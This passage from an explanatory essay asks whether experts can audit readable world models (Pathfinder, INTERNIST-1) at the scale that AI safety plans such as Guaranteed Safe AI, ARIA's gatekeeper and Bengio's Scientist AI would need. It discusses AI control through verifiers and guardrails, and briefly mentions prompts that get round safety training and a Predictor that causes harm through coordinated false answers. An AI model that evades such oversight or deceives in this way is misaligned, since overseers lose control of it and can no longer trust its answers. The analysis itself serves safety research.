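A reviewer can test for this without seeing any weights, by comparing the system's answers for patients whose displayed findings are identical. If the answers differ, something other than the displayed findings affected them. If the screen showed grades only as "yes" or "no", the biopsy model would fail as soon as someone compared two low-grade patients, one whose cancer had spread and one whose cancer had not. If the screen showed the scores 0.40 and 0.05 instead, the model would pass, because the two patients' findings would no longer be identical.

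## Whether a readable model can cover enough of the world

The networks that experts have reviewed most closely, such as CHILD and Pathfinder, each cover a small part of medicine. Some researchers who worry about powerful AI systems want models that cover far more, including how people and whole economies behave, so that they could check the consequences of an AI system's actions in advance. The amount of work experts would have to do to review such a model depends on how much of the world it covers.

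### How the work grows

Nobody knows how many probabilities a model of the wider world would need, so this estimate uses a billion purely as an illustration. Bharat Nathwani supplied 13,736 probabilities for Pathfinder in a project of about 85 hours, or some 160 an hour. At that rate, a billion would take about six million hours. The table converts this into working years of 2,000 hours and compares it with two other rates.

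| Task | Assumed rate | Working years for a billion numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying numbers from an expert's knowledge | Pathfinder: 13,736 in about 85 hours | 3,100 |
| Supplying numbers from the medical literature | INTERNIST-1: about 85,000 ratings in 50 person-years | 590,000 |
| Reviewing numbers that someone has already supplied | One minute each | 8,300 |

The work in the first figure is more feasible than it looks, because 3,100 experts could finish it in a year. But the doctors who built INTERNIST-1 looked up the evidence, and at their rate the job would take about 190 times as long. A language model could draft the numbers and save most of the work in the first two rows, but experts would still have to do the work in the third.

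The work of checking for missing arrows grows even faster. The liver network that Pradhan and colleagues built has 448 variables, which form about 100,000 pairs. Ten networks of that size joined together would have about ten million pairs, and nine out of ten would link variables from different networks. A liver specialist and a heart specialist could each check their own part, but perhaps neither would feel responsible for a missing arrow between the two. One person working eight hours a day, at one minute per pair, would need more than 50 years to check just the pairs that link different networks.

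A computer can pick out suspicious cases for reviewers, as in the swine fever study, so they don't always have to read everything. But the number of cases the computer has to compare also grows quickly with the number of signs.

### Whether the difficulty lies in the world

Critics of neural networks often call them "giant inscrutable matrices", after the grids of numbers inside them. 1a3orn (2023) argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that large models are hard to understand because they have learned from text about everything people discuss, not because they are made of matrices. Researchers have found units that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but most of a large model remains unexplained. In 1a3orn's view, any other kind of model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to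 understand.

Nobody has built a readable model that covers enough of the world to compare with a neural network, so the claim that it would be less accurate is a prediction. The pneumonia models suggest that this prediction doesn't hold for narrow subjects, since the readable model was about as accurate as the best neural networks. But the similar model for hospital readmissions was already longer than most doctors would read.

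Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position in the comments on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He thinks a probabilistic model could plausibly do the same job as a neural network with far fewer parts. If it needed 5 unlabelled numbers and the neural network needed 5,000, it would obviously be easier to understand. But if the figures were a trillion and a quadrillion, people could understand neither model. Byrnes expects a model with general intelligence to have at least millions, and possibly trillions, of unlabelled parts that a computer has inferred from data.

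A researcher who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write models as short programs that involve chance, was more optimistic. Builders can restrict a computer to programs made of parts that people understand, as one group did for handwritten characters, and language models might help name new parts. Examples of large readable models in the same thread include the Unity game engine, Pixar's film-rendering software, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Perhaps no one person understands all of any of these models, but people can still build and improve them.

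These are good examples of review by many people, each responsible for one part. Their subjects may be easier to model than medicine, though, because a few general rules cover much of what happens. A renderer can apply the same laws of light to every object, and an epidemic simulator can apply the same rules of infection to millions of people. INTERNIST-1 needed a separate profile for each of its 500 diseases, and its builders could not get the numbers for one disease from knowing another. Byrnes also doubted that anyone could put English labels on the intuitions of a leading physicist, which a generally intelligent model might have to contain.

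### Simple programs that learn complicated things

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, responds to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky about securing AI against prompts that get round its safety training. He asks what the alternative to an inscrutable system was supposed to be, and uses the fact that tyres are usually black as an example. If programmers write such facts by hand, they also have to write that some tyres are other colours and that muddy ones stop looking black, and the program becomes too long to understand. He points to Cyc, a decades-long attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand. If programmers don't write the facts in, the system has to learn them. The learning program might be short and clear, but it can still produce an inscrutable system, as happened with GPT-3, an early large language model.

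The people who replied proposed several alternatives. One said that security comes from restricting how people build a system, because it is much easier to prove something about a program written with proof in mind than about an arbitrary one. Another suggested that a system might store a billion concepts in a known format, so that people would understand how it uses them without reading them all. A third would accept an unreadable model of the world as long as people could read the system's goals.

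Only the second comes close to what doctors had with Pathfinder. They knew how the program combined its probabilities and could look up any one of them. With a billion learned concepts, they would still know how the program combined probabilities, but would have to work out what each concept meant before they could judge it. The third gives a subject expert much less to do and could miss a medical mistake, because a system with the right goals might still treat asthma as protecting people from dying of pneumonia.

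In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) gives mathematical reasons why a simple learning program would end up complicated, though he calls the argument speculative. One is Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Another is that a description shortened as far as possible looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further shortening.

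The breathlessness example is a mild case of this. The neural network needed three numbers to answer two questions, compared with five for the Bayesian network, but a doctor could no longer judge each number separately.

Neither result proves that a capable model has to be unreadable. Legg's theorem concerns how much a predictor has to contain, and a medical library contains a great deal but can still be read one page at a time. The compression argument applies to the shortest possible description, and builders can choose a longer one that people understand. They then have to decide how much extra computing to use, and perhaps how much accuracy to give up.

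### A model of the world that experts audit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use a powerful AI system without having to understand it. Suppose the system recommends drug doses. A world model predicts what each dose would do to the patient, and a safety specification defines what is acceptable, such as a risk of fatal overdose below one in a million. A verifier has to prove that the recommendations meet the specification if the world model is right. A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm the proof, so people don't need to follow it themselves, but they do need to trust the world model and the specification.

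The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column of the table lists what would be left for a subject expert to check.

| Level | World model | What an expert could check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only the AI system's behaviour |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | Its predictions |
| 2 | Learned causal models | Whether they give enough weight to models that scientists already accept |
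| 3 | Causal models "fully audited by human domain experts" | Everything |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's cells |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Level 3 requires the same kind of review that doctors and vets gave their networks, and the word "fully" sets a high standard. Two specialists supplied and agreed on everything in the 42-variable swine fever network over 12 interviews, yet the network still handled diarrhoea incorrectly for some pigs. One of the paper's examples, an AI system for medical diagnosis, requires a model of the whole human body and of the environmental factors that contribute to disease.

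Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing the ways people might behave and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In the breathlessness network, for example, nurses might tick "heart failure" only after an ultrasound, or for anyone with swollen ankles. The probability of pneumonia is 0.065 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second. If the specification requires an X-ray whenever the probability could exceed 0.10, the patient gets one under either habit. This improves on assuming that every nurse follows the definition, but someone still has to think of each habit to list it. A very long list could also make it impossible to prove any useful action safe.

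They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first reply is that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For 1,000 steps, this falls to 37 per cent. But the limit of 0.1 per cent is hard to establish. For example, nobody could have worked out from the Leeds program's tables how much less accurate it would be in other hospitals.

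Their second reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but an accurate model inside such a system could be as unreadable as 1a3orn and Byrnes expect, so the reply supports Level 1 better than Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument for the proposal, and the medical evidence partly supports it, since the INTERNIST-1 team could trace a wrong diagnosis to a particular assumption.

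### From gatekeepers to verified software

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple originally led the programme, and its first plan was close to the 2024 paper. ARIA (2025) describes a "gatekeeper" that would control the risks of other AI systems, using a formal world model and safety specifications for one area of application at a time. AI and human experts would build it together. Possible areas included energy networks and clinical trials.

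In November 2025 the agency dropped an £18 million strand of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop. Ammann adds in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof and their applications, starting with cybersecurity.

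Software is a much easier subject for this approach than medicine. A programming language can define exactly what each instruction does, whereas doctors in different hospitals disagreed about the items on the Leeds form. The world model can also be small. For translating a program between languages, Dalrymple and colleagues list only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In an American defence programme, software with components proved correct, including the core of an operating system, has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

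Even a formally verified system can rely on a model that leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into such systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be correct and the systems still vulnerable because the model omitted the relevant physics, much as a medical network can omit a variable.

Ammann expects AI to produce far more proofs than people can read, so trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and show reviewers unusual cases and counterexamples. The swine fever study suggests that this is a sensible use of computers.

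By early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would then try to break. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Neither the agency nor Ammann gives difficulty with expert review as a reason for the change of direction, so it is not evidence that broad readable models are impossible. But because of the change, the programme's first results will be of little help in judging whether experts can audit a model of patients or of society.

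### A predictor that answers in sentences

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the 2024 paper, is pursuing a different design called Scientist AI. It would predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own, and could block another AI system's action if the predicted harm was too likely. Early descriptions centred on a probabilistic world model. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio did not explicitly define that model's scope, so it may include people's social and mental lives.

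Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a sentence is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. Before training, a separate process labels measurements and proved results as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. The reason, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper by Bengio's group, is that people write many false things, and a user wants to know whether a claim is true, not whether someone would make it.

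The Predictor can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which suggests other statements that bear on the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, and the Explainer suggests "the patient has heart failure". With the figures from the breathlessness network, the Predictor would give heart failure a probability of 0.48, and pneumonia 0.065 with heart failure and 0.46 without it. The answer is then

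0.48 × 0.065 + 0.52 × 0.46 ≈ 0.27.

A doctor can question each of these numbers, and the numbers determine the answer, unlike a justification that a language model writes afterwards. But each number comes from a neural network that the doctor can't read, and if the Predictor answers directly, the doctor sees only 0.27.

LawZero's *Research* page describes the predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". That is fair for an answer with a good set of explanatory statements, but the Predictor isn't readable in the way that Pathfinder was, because reviewers have no complete diagram they can check once for all patients. The sentences that name its variables are also only labels until someone has tested them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone doesn't fix what a statement means and that evidence is needed to do so.

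The sentences do make some checks much easier. A reviewer could ask for the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and then the probability that the patient has both pneumonia and heart failure. If the second is higher, at least one answer is wrong. A Bayesian network that calculates its answers exactly can't make this mistake, but a neural network can. Bengio and colleagues warn that the Predictor's direct answers may be inconsistent. Reviewers could also ask about pairs of patients, as the swine fever researchers did, without first finding which units in the network represent fever.

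Experts would also need to review how the system sorts its training data, which outcomes it treats as harmful, and how much risk it accepts before withholding an answer. Reviewing the sorting could be an enormous job. The 2026 paper sets out what the sorting must achieve but does not provide a finished method. It also proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated false answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

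LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other AI systems.

The safety proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Most of the mistakes that doctors and vets have found in medical models are of this kind. Nathwani, for example, sincerely but wrongly said that pathologists never saw certain clusters of cells. A Predictor trained on a hospital's records could make a similar mistake, but there would be no table with a zero in it, so a pathologist would have to find the mistake from the Predictor's answers and explanatory statements.
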